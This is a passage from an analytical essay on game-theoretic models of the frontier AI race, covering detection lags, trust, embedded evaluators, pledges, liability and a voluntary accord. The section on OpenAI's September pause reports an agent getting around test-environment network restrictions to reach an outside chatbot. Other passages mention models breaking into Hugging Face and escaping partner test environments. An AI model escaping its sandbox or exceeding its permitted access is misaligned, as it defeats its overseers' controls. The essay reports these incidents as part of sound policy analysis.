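Let s be the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development. Two safe firms do better than two unsafe ones if the risk is above 1 − 1/s, but imitation favours safety only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because an unsafe firm wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and, on average, half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe firm wins half against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. If the risk is between them, firms end up unsafe although they would all be better off safe. With five firms in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94%.

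If the finish is far away, the profits from each round matter more than the prize, and losing one round does little harm. In the paper's main example, if unsafe developers are never caught, imitation favours conditional safety over constant unsafety once the risk is above 25%, while unconditional safety needs a risk above 64%. The threshold is lower for conditional safety because a conditionally safe firm copies its opponent, so an unsafe firm can exploit it only once.

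These figures assume that only the unsafe firm bears the risk. If a disaster also ruined its safe opponent, conditional safety would need a risk of more than 50% instead of 25%, because a safe firm gains less from caution when it might lose everything anyway.

Han and colleagues conclude that when the finish is far away and the risk is fairly low, governments should sometimes encourage unsafe development, because developers can be more cautious than is good for them. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, so the advice would not follow if a disaster also harmed the public.

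*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019), which presents an earlier version of the model, argues that AI firms may speed up the race and weaken safety if they announce that AGI is about to arrive, because reciprocity works only while the finish seems distant. The same would apply to a firm that privately believed it was close to AGI.

In the race from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, conditional safety does best only when the maximum risk is 90%. At 10% and 60%, the equilibrium strategies are to always be unsafe or to start unsafe and then copy the other firm. Firms using either strategy stay unsafe when they face each other, so copying can sustain a race as easily as it can sustain restraint, depending on how the firms begin.

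### How well the assumptions fit AI firms

Both firms in the pacing model know the hazard and where the safety threshold is. Real firms would have to agree on whether the hazard was nearer 4% or 9% a year, with no past disasters to measure it by. A firm that believed it was 4% would race, like the less worried firm in RAND's model.

In the model, the threshold also rises by itself. If safety researchers need the newest AI systems to make progress, slowing AI development would slow their work too, and pausing would be worth less than it is in the model. If progress depends on what the firms spend on safety, each firm has a reason to leave the spending to the other.

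The model assumes that development is free, which makes its results too pessimistic about restraint. Training a leading AI system is expensive, so a firm that slows down saves money, and this narrows the gap between the payoffs from pacing and racing. The saving is smaller for a firm that has already bought its chips.

The two firms can start at different levels, but in the main model they have the same costs and customers. If Firm A gained more from its own progress, with an a of 3 instead of 2, its lower cutoff would be 10% a year. At a hazard of 9%, it would then prefer a joint race, so permanent pacing would no longer be an equilibrium, even though Firm B would still want it. Restraint therefore depends on the firm with the most to gain from racing. The model also leaves out lock-in. Profit depends only on current capabilities, so a firm that cheats and then lets its rival catch up keeps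 none of the customers it won.

Firms also probably would not carry out a threat that endangered themselves. At a hazard of 9% a year, an endless race lowers each firm's value by about 14%. After one firm had cheated, both would gain by going back to pacing, so a firm might cheat expecting that to happen. The pacing strategy mostly avoids this problem, because the follower races only until it catches up and profits from doing so.

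The threat to race sustains restraint because only the more capable firm creates danger. If every racing firm added to the danger, the follower would make a disaster more likely by racing to catch up, so it might prefer to stay behind. The firms would then be in a game of chicken, and the threat to race would not be credible.

People don't always punish, even when the stakes are a few pounds. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, players almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when the other player defected, they carried out their threats only about half the time. Players in the AI race often answered an unsafe choice with one of their own. But doing so earned them more in that round and risked only their own winnings, so we can learn little from this about whether they would punish at a cost to themselves.

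Inconsistent punishment makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose that in the earlier two-by-two game, with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, a firm responds to cheating with an endless race half the time and overlooks it the other half. The discount factor must then be at least 2/3 instead of 1/2, the same increase that a lasting lead worth 2 per round would cause.

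## What each firm can see and believe

The threat of an endless race deters a firm from cheating only if its rival would notice. Anyone can see a new model once it is on sale, but the firm may have had it privately for months. It is even harder to see that a firm has stopped, because from outside a stopped firm looks like one between releases.

### How delay weakens the threat

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, restraint lasts if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. That assumes each firm sees what the other did at the end of every round. Suppose instead that a firm learns of cheating only after m rounds. The cheat earns 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every later round, while a firm that sticks to restraint earns 3 throughout. After multiplying each total by 1 − δ, cheating doesn't pay if

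5(1 − δ^m) + δ^m ≤ 3, or δ^m ≥ 1/2.

A two-round delay in detection raises the required δ from 0.5 to 0.71, and a four-round delay raises it to 0.84. If a round lasts a year, a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year will resist the temptation to race as long as its rival would find out within seven years. If the firm also thinks the contest has a 40% chance of ending each year, that limit falls to one year. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when firms expect the race to end soon.

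### A lead built in secret

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a detection lag to their pacing model, in which two firms can agree to advance no faster than safety does if racing is dangerous enough. Each firm now keeps a new AI model in-house for a fixed time before releasing it. Until release, the AI model is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor danger.

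Suppose one firm starts to race while the other paces. The other firm finds out only when the first of the faster models comes out. By then the cheat has gained one unit of capability per unit of time, and its rival has gained only g, the speed at which safety advances. The cheat's lead is

lag × (1 − g).

The rival can now race too, but it can't go faster than the cheat, so the lead is permanent.

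A unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. In the example with a = 2, b = 1, g = ½ and r = 3, that gain is large enough to multiply a firm's profit by more than seven if its rival makes no progress. If the unit of time is ten years, as before, the discount rate is 30% a year.

With a constant hazard of 0.9, or 9% a year, the value of cheating for each dollar of current profit is

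0.4167 − 0.0718 × exp(−2.4 × lag),

and the value of pacing is 0.40. Without a lag, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as an endless race. It overtakes pacing at a lag of about 0.61 units, or six years. A firm that cheated for that long would have a lead worth three years of racing. For as long as the race lasted, it would earn 36% more than if its rival had been level with it, and the rival would earn 46% less.

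Six years sounds like plenty of time to catch a cheat, but the limit falls quickly if racing is less dangerous. The same formula gives these limits:

| Hazard of racing | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 6% a year | 11 months |
| 7% a year | 2 years |
| 8% a year | 3.5 years |
| 9% a year | 6 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any lag |

At 10% or above, a firm prefers to pace even if its rival races, so it doesn't need to watch the rival. Below that, the time limit for discovering cheating depends on how fast the industry moves. If every rate in the example were three times as high, each limit would be a third as long. In the equivalent of the 6% row, a firm would then have to discover cheating within about three and a half months. Even at those rates, profits in a joint race would grow far more slowly than OpenAI's revenue has been growing.

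The assumption that an unreleased model is harmless is doubtful, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. If hidden models are dangerous, a firm that cheats runs the risk sooner, and an accident may expose its cheating. But a hidden AI model can also speed up its developer's research, which the payoff model leaves out. The cheating firm's lead could then keep growing even after its rival found out.

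### How far firms go when each can see the other stop

*Racing to Ruin* looks at the opposite news, that a rival has stopped. In its model, stopping is permanent and only developing new technology is dangerous.

Fudenberg and Koh first suppose that each firm sees at once when the other stops. The firms then never go beyond the point where a firm would no longer want to push ahead even if its rival stood still. If one firm stops at this ceiling, the other sees it and has nothing to gain by going on alone. Either firm can therefore end the race there by stopping, and each would rather do that than continue. Before the ceiling, stopping doesn't end the race, because the rival would gain by taking the lead.

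A firm would also stop at the ceiling if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. It would keep overestimating its gain from the next step, because the rival would take that step too.

At least one firm also continues to or beyond the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never got started. This is because, in the model, a rival's progress never reduces the percentage by which a firm's own progress raises its profit.

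One of the paper's examples, again with ten-year units, shows how far apart these points can be. Better technology raises the value of a firm's market by 3% a year. A firm that advances while an equally advanced rival stands still gains another 5% a year by taking the rival's customers. The hazard starts at 2% a year and grows by 4% a year. If the two firms could agree to stop together, they would do so at a hazard of 3% a year, because taking each other's customers gains them nothing as a pair. The floor is 4.3% and the ceiling is 8%. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute, both firms go to the ceiling. Perfect information prevents an endless race here, but the firms still reach more than twice the hazard they would choose together.

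The ceiling also depends on the danger ending when development stops. If existing models stayed dangerous, stopping would spare a firm only the additional hazard from further progress. A severe but constant hazard could not end the race, and raising the hazard by the same amount at every level would prolong it, because firms that already expect to be ruined have less to lose. This problem does not arise in the pacing model, where safety research eventually catches up if a firm pauses.

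### When news of a stop is slow

A firm that stops in secret gets nothing in return until its rival finds out. Meanwhile its technology stands still, the rival takes its customers, and the danger continues. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, so a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

To illustrate, take the rates from the pacing example (a = 20%, b = 10% and r = 30% a year) and a hazard of 25% a year for as long as either firm is developing. Each firm would then stop if it knew that the other would too. For each dollar of current yearly profit, a firm gets

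- $3.33 if both stop now
- $2.22 if both race forever
- $1.54 if it stops and its rival never finds out.

If the news takes a year on average, stopping first is worth $2.63, which is better than racing forever. If it takes five years, stopping first is worth only $1.96. An endless race is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

(hazard − a + b) / (ra),

which is 2.5 years in this case. Both firms then race until disaster strikes, although each would be better off if they stopped together. Stopping together is still an equilibrium too, so slow news makes the endless race possible without making it inevitable.

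With faster news, the firms always stop eventually. But the firm that stops second ends up slightly ahead, so each wants the other to stop first, and both may continue past the ceiling for a while. The shorter the news delay, the smaller this advantage and the sooner one of them stops.

### Doubts about the rival

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would stop if it saw a good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that each suspect their rival of being "crazy", meaning that it would never stop. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. This matters even if the rival isn't literally crazy, since a firm that saw no danger wouldn't stop either.

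Two rational firms can stop in either of two ways. They can both stop at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows once it finds out. These need different amounts of trust. With the rates from the last example, the paper's formulas give the following results:

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Trust needed to stop at an agreed moment | Trust needed to stop first | Result if trust is 75% |
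|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 69% | No amount is enough | Both stop, or both race forever |
| 2 years | 78% | 88% | Both race forever |
| 1 year | 85% | 63% | An endless race between rational firms has a probability of at most 32% |

In general, trust falls into three zones. If trust is low, every equilibrium is an endless race. If it is medium, rational firms may stop at once or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. If it is high, stopping first is worth the risk, and the more the firms trust each other, the less likely two rational firms are to race forever. The middle zone disappears when news travels fast, as in the last row.

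At 75% trust, shortening the delay from five years to two makes the agreement fail, because waiting becomes less risky. A firm that has agreed to stop can keep racing until it sees that its rival has stopped, and then stop too. With a five-year delay, it would run a serious risk of disaster while it waited. With a two-year delay, the risk is small enough to be worth taking, but the rival reasons in the same way, so neither stops. With a one-year delay, the agreement still fails for this reason, but a firm is now willing to stop first, since a rational rival will soon see that it has stopped and follow.

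With these rates, this reversal happens only within a narrow range of trust. It also happens in the paper's own example, but at a trust of only about 8%, because an endless race there is worth less than an eighth as much as a joint stop.

A firm that can restart loses less by stopping first than one that can't. Faster news should therefore help more often when firms can pause, although each might still prefer the other to pause first.

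### Who is ahead and who has slowed down

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, by contrast, the danger was lowest when teams knew nobody's capability, including their own. The results differ because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues' teams each choose a safety level once and can't respond to one another's choices, so knowing the capabilities only tells a team how much safety it has to give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm learns what its rival has done while there is still time to react, so it can make its own restraint depend on its rival's.

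Ideally, Firm B would learn that Firm A was keeping to the agreed pace without learning how good Firm A's models were. This is hard in practice, because anyone who knows how good a firm's models were at the start and how fast they have improved can estimate how good they are now. The pacing strategy requires some of this knowledge anyway, since a leader can't wait for its rival without knowing how far apart they are.

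News about a rival also helps only if the rival is holding back. A firm that learns its rival is speeding up has one more reason to race, at least in a stag hunt.

### Looking inside before a release

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, the tests covered areas including hacking, deception and the ability to work alone for long periods. Such tests can show whether a model is dangerous, but they reveal much less about how fast the company is moving, and testers may never see a model that the company keeps to itself.

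METR is an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used AI and how quickly they were progressing. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for models to be released. This is more useful to a rival, because a firm can't avoid scrutiny just by releasing nothing. But the public report came out only in May, and each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose.

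Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator of this kind could shorten or remove the detection lag. They also point out that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. A firm that can't race in secret can make a believable promise not to race, which gives its rival less reason to race. But both firms have to be open. If only Anthropic lets an evaluator in, OpenAI can trust Anthropic's restraint, but Anthropic still can't see whether OpenAI is cheating.

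### METR at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company much as its employees do. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei calls them "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work as embedded evaluators.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that at Anthropic, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the firm's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can insist on redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

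Earlier access had already provided a test of what an evaluator can tell outsiders about a firm's speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people examined internal data at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

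A rival would learn something from this, but late and imprecisely. The measured speed-up began around October 2025, and a full outside assessment appeared about a year later. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. If Anthropic had promised to go no faster than one and a half times its old pace, this estimate could not have shown whether it had kept its promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, racing is twice as fast as pacing, so a rival relying on such estimates could easily mistake one for the other.

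Part of the delay comes from writing and reviewing the reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covers the models that Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rival relying on this review would have learned of that possibility almost four months after July 15.

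The rival also can't check much of this for itself and has to take METR's word. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers go faster. This is a fair reason, since publishing the methods behind a speed-up might well intensify the race. Rivals would learn most about a firm's pace from details of its computing power and training, which are among the subjects Anthropic considers commercially sensitive.

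Even so, an outsider with access to private documents can correct a misleading impression. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic gave a best estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 for one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

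Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that one such report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, and that a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. If rival firms reason the same way, an assessment meant to build trust could make them less restrained, because firms have less reason to reciprocate restraint when they think the race is nearly over.

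### Can a rival rely on the evaluator?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, is present only for as long as Anthropic allows, and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

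These objections are strongest if METR is supposed to restrain Anthropic, as a regulator restrains a bank. But a rival only needs to learn from METR that Anthropic has sped up, because it can then punish Anthropic itself. METR needs no authority for this, and if Anthropic suddenly ended METR's access, the rival could treat that as a warning. METR's closeness to Anthropic is still a problem, because a rival gains little from a report if it suspects that the company's friends wrote it. Amodei has since proposed that the law require embedded evaluators, which could prevent a company from sending them away.

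The practice is also very new. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about both the science of evaluation and the independence of the evaluators. If two evaluators measured speed differently, a firm that was keeping its promise could appear to be breaking it, and this could start the race that the evaluators were meant to prevent.

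Huo reports that OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators. This would help Anthropic judge OpenAI's pace only if the evaluators could see OpenAI's unreleased models. If OpenAI limited their access, it might exclude the project that a rival most wanted to know about, and any delay in publishing would add to the detection lag.

An evaluator working inside both companies could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping to an agreed pace, without sharing technical details. This would come close to the ideal of revealing a firm's conduct but not its capabilities. Both companies would have to give permission and trust the evaluator with their secrets. METR reports that in two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. But an evaluator that knew both firms'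 secrets would be an attractive target, and a leak could help a firm that was behind catch up.

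## Changing the payoffs: pledges, rules, liability and customers

An evaluator can tell a firm that its rival is holding back, but the firm may still earn more by racing. Executives, economists and governments have suggested ways to change the payoffs for racing alone (T), joint restraint (R), a joint race (P) and holding back alone (S).

| Measure | Effect on a firm's payoffs | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
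| One firm's pledge | Lowers its own T and P if breaking the pledge is costly | The rival can keep racing |
| A pledge that binds both firms or neither | Rules out T and S | Someone has to check and enforce it |
| A common speed limit with penalties | Lowers T and P | It may protect the firms' profits |
| Liability for disasters | Lowers T and P | Being first still pays |
| Immediate publication of all research | Lowers T and raises S | It helps every other developer too |
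| Customers and recruits who value safety | Raises R and S | They can't judge the risk of a disaster |

### When one firm slows down alone

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates how much one lab's restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe. If one of three racing labs cuts the share of its computing power devoted to capability research from 50% to 0.06%, as the best common rule would require, the other two cut theirs only to 35%. The risk then falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three followed the rule.

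Gan concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. But it achieves 27% of the rule's reduction in risk, which is close to the lab's one-third share of the industry. Most of the gain comes from the danger that the careful lab no longer creates. Under the formulas, the risk would be 61% if its rivals had not slowed at all.

The rivals slow a little because they are now almost sure to beat the careful lab, which makes a further head start worth less to them, and because they have more to lose in a catastrophe. After a smaller cut, rivals may speed up instead if there are three or more labs and the prize is small. With only two labs, Gan's condition implies that the rival always slows at least slightly.

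The same formulas give the payoffs for two labs that choose between the common rule's 0.06% and the 11% that two racing labs would spend. One unit is the value a lab keeps whether or not it wins the prize, which is worth three units.

| A lab's situation | Payoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| It alone races (T) | 2.4 | 33% |
| Both hold back (R) | 2.0 | 6% |
| Both race (P) | 1.1 | 53% |
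| It alone holds back (S) | 0.6 | 33% |

A voluntary pledge would not hold in Gan's model because the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A lab that holds back alone removes a good part of the danger but gives up about two fifths of what it would earn in a race. In a stag hunt, a pledge could do more, because a rival that believes it has a reason to expect restraint. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its earlier pledge probably made such pledges harder to believe.

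### Calls to slow down together

A firm can instead promise to hold back if its rival does. If such a promise binds both firms, neither can get T or S, and they choose between R and P.

Anthropic called for something like this in June 2026. Its condition for a pause was that "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI preferred to leave the matter to elected governments, writing that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

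In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that Anthropic made "a genuine call to slow down". The call alone can't show whether he is right, because a conditional offer requires nothing of a firm until others accept it. A firm that wanted to race could make the offer as easily as one that wanted to stop.

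In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, but did not ask for a slowdown. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create "common knowledge" that the industry may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It is valuable in a stag hunt, where a firm races only if it doubts that its rival will hold back.

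In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let in embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first, so it had not yet promised to slow down. Amodei wrote that parts of the second were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

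The replies were friendly. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Elon Musk also said development needed to slow. In January, Hassabis had endorsed a pause by everyone, and Stephanie Chan, who signed the July statement, counted him among the leaders who support having the ability to slow down. Like the Davos remarks, these replies don't show whether any of the executives would turn down T.

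### Should firms police themselves?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way. Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public.

The objection also applies to the evaluators. Supervisors can work inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects that evaluators without this backing would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. AI companies pay so well that an evaluator working at Anthropic's offices for a fraction of what its employees earn would eventually apply for a job there.

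Amodei has since asked for legislation, which answers part of this. His November essay lists five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. The benefit to Anthropic is also no argument against a rule, because any rule that rewards restraint will benefit a firm that already shows some. Karpf is right, however, that the firms should not settle the details, because each would prefer a rule that burdens its rivals more than itself.

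### OpenAI's pause in September

On September 20, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search for information in a closed test environment got around the network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and the pause lasted until October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

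ChatGPT and the API kept running, so OpenAI lost no sales from the pause itself. It lost less than two weeks of training, plus the run in which the agent had escaped, which it decided to abandon and replace. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the second halt in three months and that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. OpenAI could lose much more from repeated pauses than from a single one.

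Besides holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026 while it worked on safety, whereas Anthropic went public in November, according to ABC News. If the delay leaves OpenAI with less money for chips, it may turn out to be the largest cost of OpenAI's restraint, although a company can have many reasons to put off a share sale.

Anthropic also slowed down, but apparently not in response to its rival. 北京商报 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. It did this after its own models broke out of test environments run by outside partners. So each firm was mainly fixing its own faults, which a firm has reason to do even if it expects its rival to race.

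### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. No accident had forced the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

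Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a six-week training delay is "very substantial" when American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". That seems fair, since Anthropic would give up half of a three-month lead.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times interprets the shorter wait as a sign of pressure from investors. If a firm finishes a new model every 13 weeks, a 14-day wait leaves it 11 weeks to use each model to develop the next, while a 90-day wait leaves it one day.

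Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. Investors evidently did not panic, though one morning proves little. A delay to training also costs less at first than a delay to a release, because the company keeps selling its existing models. These short slowdowns suggest that S is bearable for a few weeks, but they are much weaker evidence about a year. Amodei still describes stopping AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable".

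### The White House accord

On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Gan describes the four layers of control that each company is to set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work.
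3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties or limit on speed. Gan therefore predicts that it won't slow the race, since a lab gains as much from an extra month's head start as it did before.

Audits could still make the race safer by getting labs to do more safety work. In Gan's main example, each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety research. If all three spent 25%, they would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, because speed would be less dangerous. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%. If they did the same safety work but kept to the best common speed, the risk would be 4%. Making safety research 25% more productive would have a similar effect. The risk would be 63% at the old speed, but the labs would speed up and raise it to 66%.

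The model probably exaggerates this reaction. Labs that spend 75% of their computing power on capability research and 25% on safety have none left for customers. This doesn't lower their payoffs in Gan's model, which leaves out revenue during the race, but a real firm could not afford it for long. The accord may also help in a way that Gan does not model, since an auditor already inside each company could later check whether it obeys a speed limit. But the companies don't have to publish their audits, so for now a rival may learn nothing from them.

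A binding rule would need penalties. In the two-lab table, a fine of 0.5 for racing would lower T to 1.9, below R, and P to 0.6, slightly below S, making restraint the dominant strategy. That fine is about a quarter of what each lab earns under joint restraint, which would be enormous for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Even so, the fine would not deter more modest cheating. A lab that raised its research share to only 3.1% would earn 2.7 against a rival that held back, so the fine for that would have to exceed 0.7.

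### Would a joint slowdown be a cartel?

Competition authorities have reason to worry when competitors agree to improve their products more slowly. The companies would save on research and have less fear of losing customers, which raises R, but customers would wait longer for better models. If the models were not dangerous, the agreement would simply be a loss to the public. In Zhang and colleagues' release game, which leaves out harm from unsafe models, firms already release less often than would be best for society.

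The case for an agreement therefore depends on the danger. A slower pace also has one advantage for customers, because labs can serve them with computing power not used for research. Gan's model has no prices or demand, so it can't show whether customers would gain or lose overall.

American law permits some cooperation between rivals. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which the authorities weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting instead of condemning them automatically. Under this approach, an agreement on safety standards looks much less legally risky than one on prices or output, and a limit on the speed of research falls in between. The law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even the regular meetings planned under the accord may raise antitrust concerns.

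Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to work on safety, while Amodei thought some coordination would need the government's help. Both can be right, because a firm can test its own models for as long as it likes, but two firms that agree on how fast to develop theirs could break antitrust law. Legislation would avoid much of this problem, because the firms would be following the law instead of an agreement with each other.

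### Liability

A firm that had to pay for the damage its models caused would have less reason to rush. Choi and colleagues ask how much it should pay. Let D be the total harm from a disaster, and let C be what customers gain from a safe model for each $1 of the firm's profit. If u is the chance that the model is unsafe, a release now is worth

(1 − u)(1 + C) − uD

to society, and

(1 − u) − uL

to the firm, where L is its liability. Dividing the first expression by 1 + C gives the second if

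L = D/(1 + C).

The firm should therefore pay less than the whole harm. If a disaster does harm of 30 and customers gain $2 for each $1 of profit, the right liability is 10. A firm liable for all 30 would hold back any model with more than a 3% chance of being unsafe, even though society would want models released at a risk of up to 9%.

When liability is set correctly, the choice that is best for the two firms together is also best for society, but each firm may do better by choosing differently. In the worked example of the release game, L was 5, which is the correct value if D is 10 and C is 1. Both firms still released untested models when the first to enter kept 85% of the market.

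A court could offset this by making firms pay more. In that example, both firms waiting is an equilibrium once L exceeds about 5.3, and waiting is the dominant strategy above about 6.5. But the right surcharge depends on how much of the market an early firm keeps, which no court knows. The surcharge would also make a firm without rivals too careful. At a liability of 6.5, such a firm would hold back a model with a 15% chance of being unsafe, even though society would prefer release at any chance up to 17%.

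*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause "when they fail to exercise reasonable care". In Choi and colleagues' model, firms pay whether or not they were careful. If courts accepted thorough tests as reasonable care, Amodei's version would fall mainly on firms that skipped them. It would lower the payoffs to racing (T and P) and largely spare the payoffs to restraint (R and S), making restraint more attractive. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability is necessary but not enough, since no company could pay for a very large disaster.

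Choi and colleagues also suggest weakening first-mover advantage, for example through public support for open models and for researchers who need computing power. They expect this to also make AI systems less alike, which would reduce the gain from being first. But they doubt governments can change these things enough, and conclude that direct regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, may be necessary.

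### If labs published everything

A more radical way to remove head starts is for every lab to publish its capability research immediately. Gan shows that this would slow labs to the pace the best common rule would set, even if no one imposed that rule. No lab could get ahead, because all would have the same findings. Each lab's discoveries would also move the whole industry forward, so a lab that sped up would expose itself to all of the extra danger instead of only part of it.

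With two labs, the payoffs for racing alone (T) and for restraint alone (S) become equal, because both labs always arrive at the same time. If one spends 11% of its computing power on research and the other 0.06%, each gets a payoff between 1.3 and 1.4. Each still gets 2.0 if both show restraint and 1.1 if both race, so restraint is now the dominant choice.

Gan lists three ways in which reality would fall short:

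- **Publication takes time.** In Gan's main example, a delay of one month improves a lab's odds of winning the prize by about 8%.
- **Labs would keep some research private.** They could then get ahead again.
- **Foreign rivals can read the findings too.** Gan's model leaves them out.

The idea in its pure form probably fails because publication would let many more developers reach the frontier, which would add to the danger. Companies are also moving away from publication, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence show. Publishing safety research is much easier to defend, but it doesn't remove anyone's head start.

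### Customers who pay for safety

Competition can also reward care. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one AI developer sells access to its model to several competing companies. These might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each error costs the agency money, and either the agency or the developer can reduce errors by collecting more data for safety training.

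Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit, because an agency with fewer errors has lower costs and can take business from the others. The developer may spend too little, because it shares the benefits with its customers when they negotiate the price. If a safer model would save five agencies $10 million each, and the developer can capture half of that through higher fees, it will spend no more than $25 million on an improvement worth $50 million. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum raises spending on safety, but a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

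Frontier AI firms are in the developer's position when they sell other businesses access to their AI. Tsoy's result therefore suggests that their customers will push them towards safety, but not far enough. Tsoy's model covers only frequent, limited errors, not catastrophes. An agency that buys a more reliable chatbot gets the benefit itself, but a customer who pays extra for a careful lab's model is no safer from a disaster that another lab causes. Few customers will therefore pay extra to prevent catastrophes.

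### The race to the top

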